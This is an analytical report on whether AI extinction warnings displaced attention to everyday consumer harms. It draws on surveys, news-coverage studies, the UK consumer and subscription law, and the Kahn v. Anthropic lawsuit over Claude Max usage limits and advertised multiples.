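Five headlines also provide little exposure to AI risk. An audience at Harvard University got much more in March 2026, at a talk, two-sided conversation and question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards for the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70 per cent. People who choose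 to attend such an event are not typical, and the surveys asked only about existential risk. Repeating them with a few questions about present harms would be an inexpensive way to test whether greater exposure displaces concern about those harms.

Rating dangers also differs from choosing between them. A participant can rate every danger highly without giving anything up, but a voter has one vote and a committee has a limited number of hearing days. In their earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, to support a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, to give their views on AI policy. These tasks are closer to choices, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis is based on the ratings.

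In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review of research on treating AI systems as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but consider the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention still open. That distinction is about right. They also cite an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. That gap could exist even if no member of the public had changed their mind. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present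 ones.

The critics' argument is mostly about institutions. Even Swoboda and colleagues, who doubt most of it, concede that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms. A survey of newspaper readers can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it better by recruiting legislative staff or agency lawyers, having half of them read warnings about extinction, and then asking all of them to divide a fixed number of working hours among several files, including one about a misleading subscription.

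### How much of the news is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted how often the press in 27 countries writes about different dangers of AI. They searched a global news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". The search returned about 1.2 million links. They kept those from national news outlets for which they had a political bias rating, then tried to download the articles. Most downloads failed because of paywalls and dead links, leaving 42,853 articles, 43 per cent of them from the United States.

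OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect in a sentence, which gave 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, starting from an existing list of AI risks and adding a category whenever a summary did not fit. GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of the 16,312 articles, or about 1,180. That is less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles the team had downloaded. Societal risks, a broad group that includes job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the 16,312. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Environmental risks were the least common of the six groups reported, at 1.86 per cent. Existential risks were more common in Europe (9.0 per cent) than in North America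 (6.7 per cent), and in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent).

The instructions to GPT-4o mistakenly defined "existential threats" with a sentence about unequal access to AI and fairness, nearly identical to the definition of ethical risks. The label itself seems to have been enough for the model to classify most items correctly. In the hand-sorted sample, it found 95 per cent of the existential risks, and 75 per cent of the items it labelled existential were existential. Those rates imply that the model labelled somewhat too many items as existential, so the true share is probably below 7 per cent.

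No category covers prices, quotas or subscriptions. "Economic risks" means dangers to jobs, trading and the financial system. The nearest categories are "user experience" (problems that undermine users' satisfaction and trust), with 36 of the 1,060 hand-sorted items, and "disruption of service" (reduced access to an AI system), with 6. Existential risk has 38. Allaham and colleagues left both of the nearest categories out of their main comparison because GPT-4o was poor at recognising the larger groups they belonged to.

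The researchers created a category for risks to the news media based on only five items. If even five items had complained about the price of AI products, those complaints would probably have got a category too, unless they were scattered among privacy, discrimination and user experience. The search terms may also have missed some of these complaints. An article about a supermarket's "pricing algorithm" that used none of the 41 terms would not have entered the sample.

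On this evidence, everyday commercial harms get little space in news about AI, but extinction does not get much either. About a quarter of the articles that mentioned any harm mentioned economic risks, more than three times as many as mentioned existential risks. If other AI problems are crowding out coverage of subscriptions, they are more likely to be jobs, deepfakes and privacy. The count cannot confirm this, because it combines almost three years of articles, whereas Grunewald's indicators follow attention over time. It also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a passing mention, though front pages may matter more to politicians.

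### Asking about one worry at a time

Polls give very different impressions depending on whether people can express several worries or must pick one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. Of the roughly 2,000 people surveyed in each of five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60 per cent were also concerned about losing control of AI. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77 per cent that people would use it to cause political chaos. Many people therefore hold several of these worries at once, as Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would suggest.

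The results look different when researchers are asked for their main worry. Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, collected thousands of written answers from AI researchers about their concerns. Its *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent were most worried about existential risk, which did not reach the top ten. A researcher can agree with the median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

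*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of concern in more detail, though it surveyed experts rather than the public. The experts assessed 24 AI risks. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for all 24 and above 10 per cent for several. Those several included weapons and cyberattacks, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which critics usually count among the neglected present harms. The experts also considered finance one of the three most vulnerable sectors, and AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable group. To these experts, then, a risk can be both a present problem and a possible catastrophe, which makes it harder to classify the time officials spend on it as attention to one or the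 other, except in a few clear cases such as misleading subscription pages.

### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings would move people to act. Their October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the participant chose the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Pollsters like this method, called maximum difference scaling, because it prevents people from rating everything as important.

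Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did noticeably better. Those also concern catastrophic risk, so people seem to respond weakly to extinction in particular rather than to mass death in general. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

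The researchers tested no theme on prices or subscriptions, so a message about hidden fees might have scored above jobs or below extinction. The method also yields only relative scores, so a message can finish last and still persuade some people. Because one theme's success necessarily lowers another's score, the test can't detect crowding out. The finding has some credibility because the researchers say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, and they would presumably have welcomed evidence that such warnings work on everyone else.

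They advise campaigners to talk about present harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, might lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and liability for developers, though they concede that it might equally stop at age limits for chatbots. Under this strategy, people who fear extinction hope to benefit from attention to everyday harm rather than compete with it.

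If extinction warnings rarely move the public to act, they are unlikely to prompt enough letters to legislators to crowd out complaints about subscriptions. But the five-country survey also found that people rank AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely decide what happens to it. A warning signed by famous scientists and company chiefs might then change a government's agenda without changing what most voters want from it.

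## The 2023 extinction warnings and the Bletchley Park summit

In Britain in 2023, catastrophic AI risk went from a specialists' worry to the subject of an international summit within eight months, while a large consumer-protection bill was going through Parliament. The change was sudden enough to allow a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT had appeared only in November 2022 and OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Both releases raised interest in AI problems of every kind.

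### Two warnings and a summit

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. The signatories called on developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The dangers they listed included propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Kingdon's terms, the statement raised a problem but proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

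Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded by calling a summit. The UK government's September 2023 introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, limited it to two risks: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national institutions could deal with those better.

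Critics also objected to the term "frontier model". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it a moving target that left existing models out of governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that the government nonetheless renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.

Just before the summit, the Trades Union Congress and two digital-rights groups coordinated an open letter to Sunak, signed by more than a hundred organisations, experts and campaigners. The signatories complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few large companies a prominent place. Their examples included people dismissed by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled when applying for a loan.

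Ministers, company executives, researchers and some civil-society groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to work towards a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks but set no binding rules. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Participants also discussed AI's wider effects on society, but three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness.

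The summit's organisers deliberately weighted its agenda towards catastrophic risk, but that alone does not show that consumer protection was crowded out. The open letter's signatories had a stronger complaint about access, because a government that invites AI companies to discuss one danger also gives them a chance to influence its views on others.

### Grunewald's five indicators

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald published an analysis of whether the year's warnings had drawn attention or resources away from AI's present harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. He examined five kinds of evidence and considered each weak on its own, but concluded that together they gave some reason to think the warnings had not had this effect so far.

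The first was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job displacement, which suggests that fear of extinction had not crowded out other concerns. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". Since June, members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker evidence, because an international meeting has good reason to choose dangers that cross borders.

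This evidence rules out the simplest version of crowding out, in which officials forget about present harms. It can't show whether the order would have gone further on fraud or deception if nobody had mentioned extinction. The bills are even weaker evidence because Congress had not passed them.

For searches, Grunewald used Google data on 14 topics, among them algorithmic bias, copyright, and well-known critics and their organisations. Interest in 11 of them was higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. But interest in AI as a whole was growing too, so he tried to separate the two influences. His model amounts roughly to

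interest in a topic = a + b × interest in extinction risk + c × interest in AI generally + other influences.

A negative b means that interest in extinction reduces interest in the topic. For ten topics, the estimate of b could not be distinguished from zero. The table shows the other four. All figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much each series normally varies.

| Search topic | Estimated b | 95 per cent interval | Change after the warnings |
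|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Copyright had the largest rise of the 14 topics and also the most negative b. If the model is right, people searched for copyright more than before but less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Grunewald considered the copyright figures fairly uninformative because most copyright searches have nothing to do with AI. He named copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, although the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. The gains went to Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and to Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the extinction warnings.

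The estimates are causal only if the "other influences" on each series are unrelated, and Grunewald conceded that they probably aren't. For example, a televised hearing at which senators ask about both extinction and bias would lead people to look up both. In the model, it would then appear that interest in extinction had raised interest in bias. Such shared events push b upwards and so tend to hide crowding out, which tilts the results towards Grunewald's conclusion.

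His third indicator was the number of Twitter followers of people who work on present harms. These people gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, with sudden jumps around then for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. But all three publicly disputed the extinction warnings, so some of their new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in news about bias or surveillance. Their follower counts could therefore have risen even if attention to the harms themselves fell.

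Funding is better evidence, because grants pay for work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say how many years the funding would cover.

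Foundations take months to decide on grants, so they may have started considering some of these before the warnings. Grunewald claimed only that the figures made the worst and most immediate losses implausible. The warnings may even have brought the critics' side more money, if donors gave more because they thought the extinction debate was leaving a gap.

The last piece of evidence was an analogy with the question of whether climate change has distracted governments from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. In richer countries, the share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over three decades, even as concern about the climate grew. Grunewald cautioned that the share could have fallen despite some distraction, and that rich countries had largely brought their air pollution under control before they took up climate change.

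None of the five indicators measures consumer protection directly, though the coverage of fraud and deception in Biden's order comes closest. The British consumer bill is a more direct test of whether AI risk crowded out protections on subscriptions and prices, because it needed time from the same government that was organising the summit.

### The consumer bill that passed in the same months

*The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (Woods, 2023) traces the legislation to two consultation papers from 2021, well before the extinction warnings. The government introduced the bill on 25 April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement. According to Westminster Brief's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the House of Commons debated the bill's principles on 17 May and sent it to a committee in June. The Commons passed it less than three weeks after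 the Bletchley summit. It became law on 24 May 2024, two days after Sunak called a general election.

Five months passed between the committee's first sitting in June and the next Commons debate on the bill's details, on 20 November. Ministers were preparing the summit for most of that time, so this gap is the first place to look for crowding out. But it also included the summer recess, the party conferences and the end of the parliamentary session, after which the government had to restart the bill formally. Ministers were also preparing contested changes to the bill's other half, which regulates the largest technology companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *Amendments to the Digital Markets, Competition, and Consumers Bill Passed* (2023) describes new procedural rights for those companies among the amendments of 20 November.

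The consumer bill and the summit drew on different resources. The business department ran the bill, and the science department ran the summit. Sunak's government never introduced a bill on frontier models, so none competed with the consumer bill for days in Parliament. Both projects could have used the prime minister's time, but a bill with a sponsoring minister, a government majority and two years of preparation needs little of it.

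The Act strengthened the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the agency that enforces British competition and consumer law. Woods explains that the CMA previously had to go to court to make a company stop an unlawful practice. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, order compensation and impose fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. It cannot use these powers against earlier conduct. The CMA promised to start with the worst conduct, including hidden fees, unfair contract terms and objectively false information. It also promised to follow the government's instruction to support economic growth and keep burdens on business low.

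The Act also covers subscriptions. Sellers must give clear information before a customer signs up, send regular reminders and make it easy to leave. A customer who joined online must be able to cancel online. Customers also get a new 14-day cooling-off period when a free or discounted trial becomes a full-price subscription, or when a contract of a year or more renews itself.

If a customer forgets about a £240-a-year AI subscription and cancels ten days after it renews, they would pay about £6.60 for those ten days and get the rest back under the refund rules in the UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026). Businesses had objected that people would use a service heavily for a few days and then leave, but the government saw no substantial risk of this at renewal. A customer on a monthly plan who never had a trial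 gets reminders and an easy way to cancel, but no cooling-off period at each renewal.

These rules cover gyms and meal kits as well as chatbots, but they may do more for people who pay for AI services than many laws with AI in the title.

### Paris, New Delhi and a new name for the institute

Catastrophic risk remained central at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but not at the one France held in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, jobs and public benefit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The final statement included consumer protection in a long list of items. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national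 security.

Days later Britain changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore kept much of its work on catastrophic risk, while ministers excluded bias, one of the critics' subjects. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress.

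Misleading prices and subscription traps remained as marginal at the Paris summit as they had been at Bletchley, even though talk of catastrophe had receded. Much of the attention it had received went to investment and economic development instead. This suggests that something other than concern about extinction was keeping these consumer harms off the programme. The simplest explanation is that heads of government do not usually hold summits about such problems.

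### What delayed the subscription rules

The subscription part of the Act offers a sharper test because it could not take effect without further regulations, which the government had to write after 2024. Ministers first planned to start the new rules in spring 2026, but on 20 November 2025 they postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest. According to National Law Review's *Implementation of New UK Subscription Contract Regime Delayed* (2025), the government said that civil servants needed longer to analyse consultation replies and businesses needed longer to prepare. In April 2026 the consumer minister, Kate Dearden (2026), moved the expected start to spring 2027, with the regulations to follow "when parliamentary time allows".

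The consultation closed in February 2025 with 75 responses, and the government took 14 months to answer them. Some of the questions were difficult. Museums and heritage charities feared that visitors would join, see several sites in a fortnight and then claim back nearly the whole fee, and the government eventually excluded many charitable memberships. Companies disagreed about refunds for digital content. The officials who had to settle these ordinary disputes about who pays were not the ones testing frontier models.

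Dearden's phrase about parliamentary time is the only official hint of a crowded agenda. But regulations of this kind need much less of Parliament's time than a bill does, usually a short debate in each House. By April 2026 the summits had also shifted their focus away from catastrophic risk, so the extinction warnings of 2023 are unlikely to have been what was taking up Parliament's time.

The government estimates that people in Britain spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, and that the rules will benefit consumers by £400 million a year. At that rate, delaying the rules from April 2026 to January 2027 costs consumers about £300 million. The true cost is probably lower, because the draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* cover only contracts that people sign after the rules take effect, and the savings will take time to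 build up.

In August 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, brought the rules' start date forward to January 2027. The change had nothing to do with AI and was one of a series of "everyday fixes" for the cost of living. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living* (2026) also announced a consultation on banning fake discounts outright. This is close to Kingdon's policy window, because the proposal had been ready for some time, household budgets were a pressing concern, and a new leader wanted early results. In early December 2026 the draft regulations, with a start date of 1 January 2027, still needed the approval of both Houses.

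Events in Britain happened in the opposite order to what crowding out predicts. The bill passed the Commons in the year of the warnings, and the subscription rules were delayed twice after the summits had moved on. The CMA's fining powers took effect in 2025, but Parliament had already voted for them.

One country and one Act cannot settle the question. Laws take so long to prepare that, if AI distracted the government in 2023, the effect might appear only years later, in the absence of consumer proposals that ministers would otherwise have started that year. On enforcement, at least, the CMA did not wait for the new rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the CMA was already examining subscriptions under other parts of the Act.

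## Usage quotas and the lawsuit over Claude Max

Karl Kahn, an American customer, sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in the federal court for northern California on 14 June 2026. He alleges that its most expensive personal plans, called Claude Max, provide far less use than advertised. He is suing under laws that apply to sellers of almost anything. The dispute is about how two usage quotas work together, one lasting a few hours and the other a week.

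### Why AI subscriptions have quotas

Every chatbot reply takes computing time on expensive chips, and some replies take far more than others. The model processes the whole conversation along with each new question, so a question usually takes more computing late in a long exchange than at the start. Larger models need more computing for each word. Coding agents use a great deal because they work through a task in many steps and read many files. The June 2026 news story *lawsuit claims anthropic misled users on claude usage limits* reports that Anthropic tells customers how many messages they can send depends on message length, attached files, conversation length and the model or feature.

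On a flat monthly plan, the provider's costs rise with use but its income doesn't. Flat plans also attract the heaviest users, who gain the most from them. The Miami Herald's *AI is getting worse as Google and Anthropic nerf AI models*, from May 2026, reports that Anthropic had just raised its estimate of what an average developer spends per active day on Claude Code, its coding agent, from $6 to $13. Its estimate of the daily spending that 90 per cent of developers stay within rose from $12 to $30. Over 20 working days, the new figures come to $260 and $600, while a subscriber to Anthropic's Pro plan pays at most $20 a month. The estimates presumably reflect the prices Anthropic charges customers who pay by use, so its own costs may be much lower.

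A provider in this position can raise the price, charge by use, cap use, or make each answer cheaper to produce. Anthropic caps use with both a five-hour session limit, which stops a few people from taking up too much capacity at busy times, and a weekly limit, which controls the total. It announced the weekly limits in July 2025, after some customers had used Claude Code very heavily. A subscriber who reaches a limit has to wait for it to reset or, on some plans, pay for more use.

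Subscribers cannot easily check how much usage they are getting. Anthropic shows them the percentage of their weekly limit they have used, but Kahn complains that it does not state the limit in hours, queries or tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

### The calculation from Anthropic's emails

Anthropic sold two versions of Max, at $100 and $200 a month, and its sales page invited customers to choose "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". When it announced the weekly limits, it emailed subscribers an estimate of how many hours of work most of them could expect each week. Each email gave figures only for the subscriber's own plan, but Kahn (2026) put the three emails side by side in *Class Action Complaint*. The table gives the hours for Sonnet 4, a Claude model of the time.

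| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly hours in the emails | Weekly hours if the multiples held | Actual multiple of Pro | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1 | $0.05–0.12 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5 | $0.08–0.17 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6 | $0.10–0.19 |

The multiples come from dividing each plan's hours by Pro's: 140 ÷ 40 = 3.5 and 240 ÷ 40 = 6, with the same results at the upper ends of the ranges. Some figures exceed the 168 hours in a week because a subscriber can run several copies of Claude Code at once. For the price per hour, Kahn divided the monthly price by the weekly hours times 4.3, the approximate number of weeks in a month. (The complaint rounds some of these prices down, so they are up to a cent lower there.)

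The sales page also offered Max 20x with the words "Save 50%", which is correct if the advertised multiples are accurate. Five times Pro for $100 is $20 per Pro-sized allowance, and 20 times Pro for $200 is $10. With the weekly multiples from the emails, however, those prices are about $29 and $33. A subscriber who used the whole weekly Sonnet 4 allowance would therefore have paid about 17 per cent more per hour on Max 20x than on Max 5x, and two-thirds more than on Pro at $20.

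According to the emails, Max 5x subscribers got 15 to 35 hours a week of Opus 4, a more powerful model, and Max 20x subscribers got 24 to 40. Max 20x therefore cost twice as much as Max 5x but provided 1.1 to 1.6 times as many hours. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no Opus figure, so Kahn assumed that they got a fifth of the Max 5x hours, which means Max 20x provided six to eight times as many hours as Pro. This assumption is generous to Anthropic, because it accepts the "5x" claim that he disputes. If Max 5x provided only 3.5 times as much Opus as Pro, as it did with Sonnet, Max 20x would provide between 4 and about 5.6 times as much as Pro.

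The emails are Anthropic's own statements, so they are strong evidence of what it expected to provide in summer 2025, but weaker evidence of what Kahn bought. He upgraded to Max 5x in January 2026 and to Max 20x that April, and Anthropic could have changed its models and limits by then. The hours were also rough estimates for "most" users. Kahn's own experience is consistent with the emails, though, since he found that one five-hour session, used to the full, could take 15 per cent of his week's allowance.

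### Per session or per month

Anthropic answered that the multiples referred to each five-hour session. According to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), it argued that the plan terms made this clear and that only "impermissible leaps" could lead a customer to think otherwise. It also said that its website disclosed both the session and weekly limits. In Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, the company calls the suit a failed effort to accuse it of deception.

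Whether a subscriber gets 20 times as much use as on Pro depends on how many sessions they fill. If S is the allowance for a session, W is the allowance for a week, and the subscriber fills n sessions in the week, then

weekly use = the smaller of n × S and W.

Kahn's 15 per cent implies that a Max 20x subscriber could fill between six and seven sessions before reaching the weekly limit. Someone who fills five sessions a week would not reach the limit on either plan, and so gets the full 20 times as much usage from Max 20x as from Pro. If the weekly limit on Max 20x is also six times Pro's, a Pro subscriber could fill about 22 sessions a week. Someone who wanted to fill ten would then get about 13 times as much from Max 20x as from Pro, and someone who wanted to fill 22 or more would get only six times as much. These figures combine an estimate from 2025 with one customer's experience in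 2026, so they are only illustrative.

Anthropic's reading is therefore accurate for people who work in a few intense bursts, since they benefit from larger sessions. But someone who pays $200 a month for a coding agent probably uses it most days, and such customers would have lost the most from the weekly limit.

In its description of Pro, Anthropic promised at least five times the free plan's usage "per session". A customer who had read that might have expected the Max multiples to work the same way. But the description also shows that Anthropic knew how to state the qualification in a single phrase, and the invitation to choose Max did not include it.

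### The ruling of 6 November

Solomon Smith, a Max 5x subscriber, joined Kahn as a plaintiff before the court ruled. They want to represent everyone in the United States who bought a Max plan through Anthropic's website or desktop app, a group Kahn puts in the thousands. Anthropic asked the court to dismiss every claim, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted part of that request on 6 November 2026. The legal website Justia published the decision as *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*.

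Tse began with California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits deceptive advertising. The plaintiffs must show that the advertising could mislead "a significant portion of the general consuming public", or of the customers it targets, when they act reasonably. Courts rarely dismiss a case on this point before hearing evidence, and at this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

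He found the advertising plausibly misleading mainly because customers pay monthly, so they could reasonably take "20x more usage than Pro" to mean 20 times as much per month. He accepted for the purposes of the motion that Max 5x and Max 20x allowed 3.5 and 6 times as much weekly use of Sonnet 4 as Pro. He also noted that, oddly, the two limits may cause a Max 20x subscriber to run out for the week sooner than a Max 5x subscriber. One customer had complained of this after using half of the week's allowance by the third day.

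Anthropic's disclosures did not persuade Tse. An asterisk beside "more usage" on the sales page led only to a notice that limits applied. According to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), Tse wrote that the explanation about sessions was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". According to Kahn's complaint, a customer had to click on "usage limits", which opened a page of advice on managing usage, and from there go to an article about the Max plan. That article did not define a session, and customers did not have to open it to subscribe.

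Anthropic also argued that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the Act, but Tse rejected the argument. If he had agreed, one of the state's main consumer laws would not have covered such subscriptions, however misleading the advertising.

The company's objection that the plaintiffs were not "consumers" succeeded against Kahn. The Act protects people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, and Tse found that Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude Max that way. Kahn had said he wanted it for programming and needed more usage for his "projects". This part of the ruling could matter well beyond the case, because many people who hit the limits of a coding agent use it to earn money, and the Act does not protect them even if they read the same sales page and paid the same $200 as a hobbyist.

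The table shows the outcome for the main claims, combining the order with Constantin's account.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Smith | Goes ahead |
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Kahn | Dismissed; Kahn may add detail about personal use |
| Unfair Competition Law | Dismissed; plaintiffs may amend |
| False Advertising Law | Dismissed; plaintiffs may amend |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
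| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |

Tse had found the advertising plausibly misleading, so the claim under the False Advertising Law probably failed because it did not meet some other legal requirement.

Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. This was probably part of the plaintiffs' remaining claim, for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. That covenant is a duty not to deprive the other party of what a contract was meant to provide. Suppose a customer pays $200 on the first of the month and the company cuts the weekly allowance on the tenth. For the remaining three weeks, the customer gets less usage than they paid for. Anthropic's sales page warned that the company could change prices and plans at its discretion, which makes such a claim harder to win than one about a specific number in an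 advertisement.

None of this establishes that Anthropic deceived anyone. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations, and the court has yet to decide whether they can represent other subscribers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend their complaint, and that Anthropic would otherwise have to answer the existing one by 16 December.

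### New names and new multiples

Around the beginning of November, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with a plan called Ultra at the same price of $200 a month. Radar Digital says Ultra offers ten times Pro's weekly capacity and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. The $100 plan is now called Max and offers five times Pro's capacity per session and per week.

The number advertised for the $200 plan has halved, but it now refers to weekly use. If the plaintiffs' figure of six times Pro was still accurate just before the change, subscribers' weekly allowance rose by two-thirds relative to Pro. The apparent discount for buying more has gone, because both larger plans now cost $20 for each Pro-sized weekly allowance, the same as Pro when billed monthly.

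The timing suggests the lawsuit may have influenced the wording, but Anthropic could also have been responding to customers' complaints or competition. New customers got a clearer description before the judge had ruled. People who bought the old plans will get money back only through the court or a settlement.

### Google's limits and quieter cuts

Google, like Anthropic, rationed its subscribers more tightly in 2026. In May, it emailed customers to say that its Gemini app would have "compute-based usage limits", effective immediately. According to the Miami Herald, customers who exceed the limit have to wait up to five hours, and there is also a weekly limit. Complex questions and advanced models use up the allowance faster. Google also applied similar limits to its film-making tool Flow and its coding tool Antigravity, and removed the 1,000 monthly credits from its basic paid plan.

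Google told subscribers to its AI Pro plan that their limit was four times that of people who don't pay. As with "20x", it is unclear whether the multiple applies to the five-hour limit, the weekly limit, or both. Customers can learn little from it about how much work they can get done, because Google does not state the free allowance and can change it. Google could halve both allowances, and AI Pro's would still be four times as large.

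Providers can also save computing by using less of it for each answer, which is much harder for customers to notice. Many models can do more or less reasoning before they reply. A company that needs to cut the computing for each subscriber by 30 per cent can reduce the weekly allowance by that much, and customers will see their usage meter run down sooner. Or it can reduce the reasoning behind each answer and leave the allowance unchanged. This is like a food company putting less cereal in the same box, except that customers can't measure the reduction.

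Something like this happened with Claude in spring 2026, when users said it had become less capable and Anthropic confirmed a decline after several weeks. The company had lowered the model's reasoning effort, and the model had other faults. Similar complaints about ChatGPT rest on weaker evidence. Users spotted a test version with fewer settings for how hard the model should think. An OpenAI product lead replied that it was a small test and that the company did not intend to take capability away from Pro subscribers.

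It is unsettled whether an undisclosed cut in quality breaks consumer law, and *Kahn v. Anthropic* does not resolve it. Subscribers could argue that failing to disclose the cut is a deceptive omission, since answer quality is the main thing they pay for. The case would be clearest if a company displayed the name of its best model while secretly sending questions to a cheaper one, because the displayed name would be false.

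A claim that the company lowered reasoning effort under an unchanged model name would be harder to win. The company has given no figure for quality that a court could compare with what it delivered. Companies also adjust their models constantly, often for the better, and most customers would not expect a notice each time. A plaintiff would have to show that answers became worse overall, that the company knew, and that customers would have paid less had they been told. Benchmark scores from before and after a change might help, but individual subscribers rarely keep them. The rejected claim about limits that tightened during a billing period is also discouraging, since customers could see that change.

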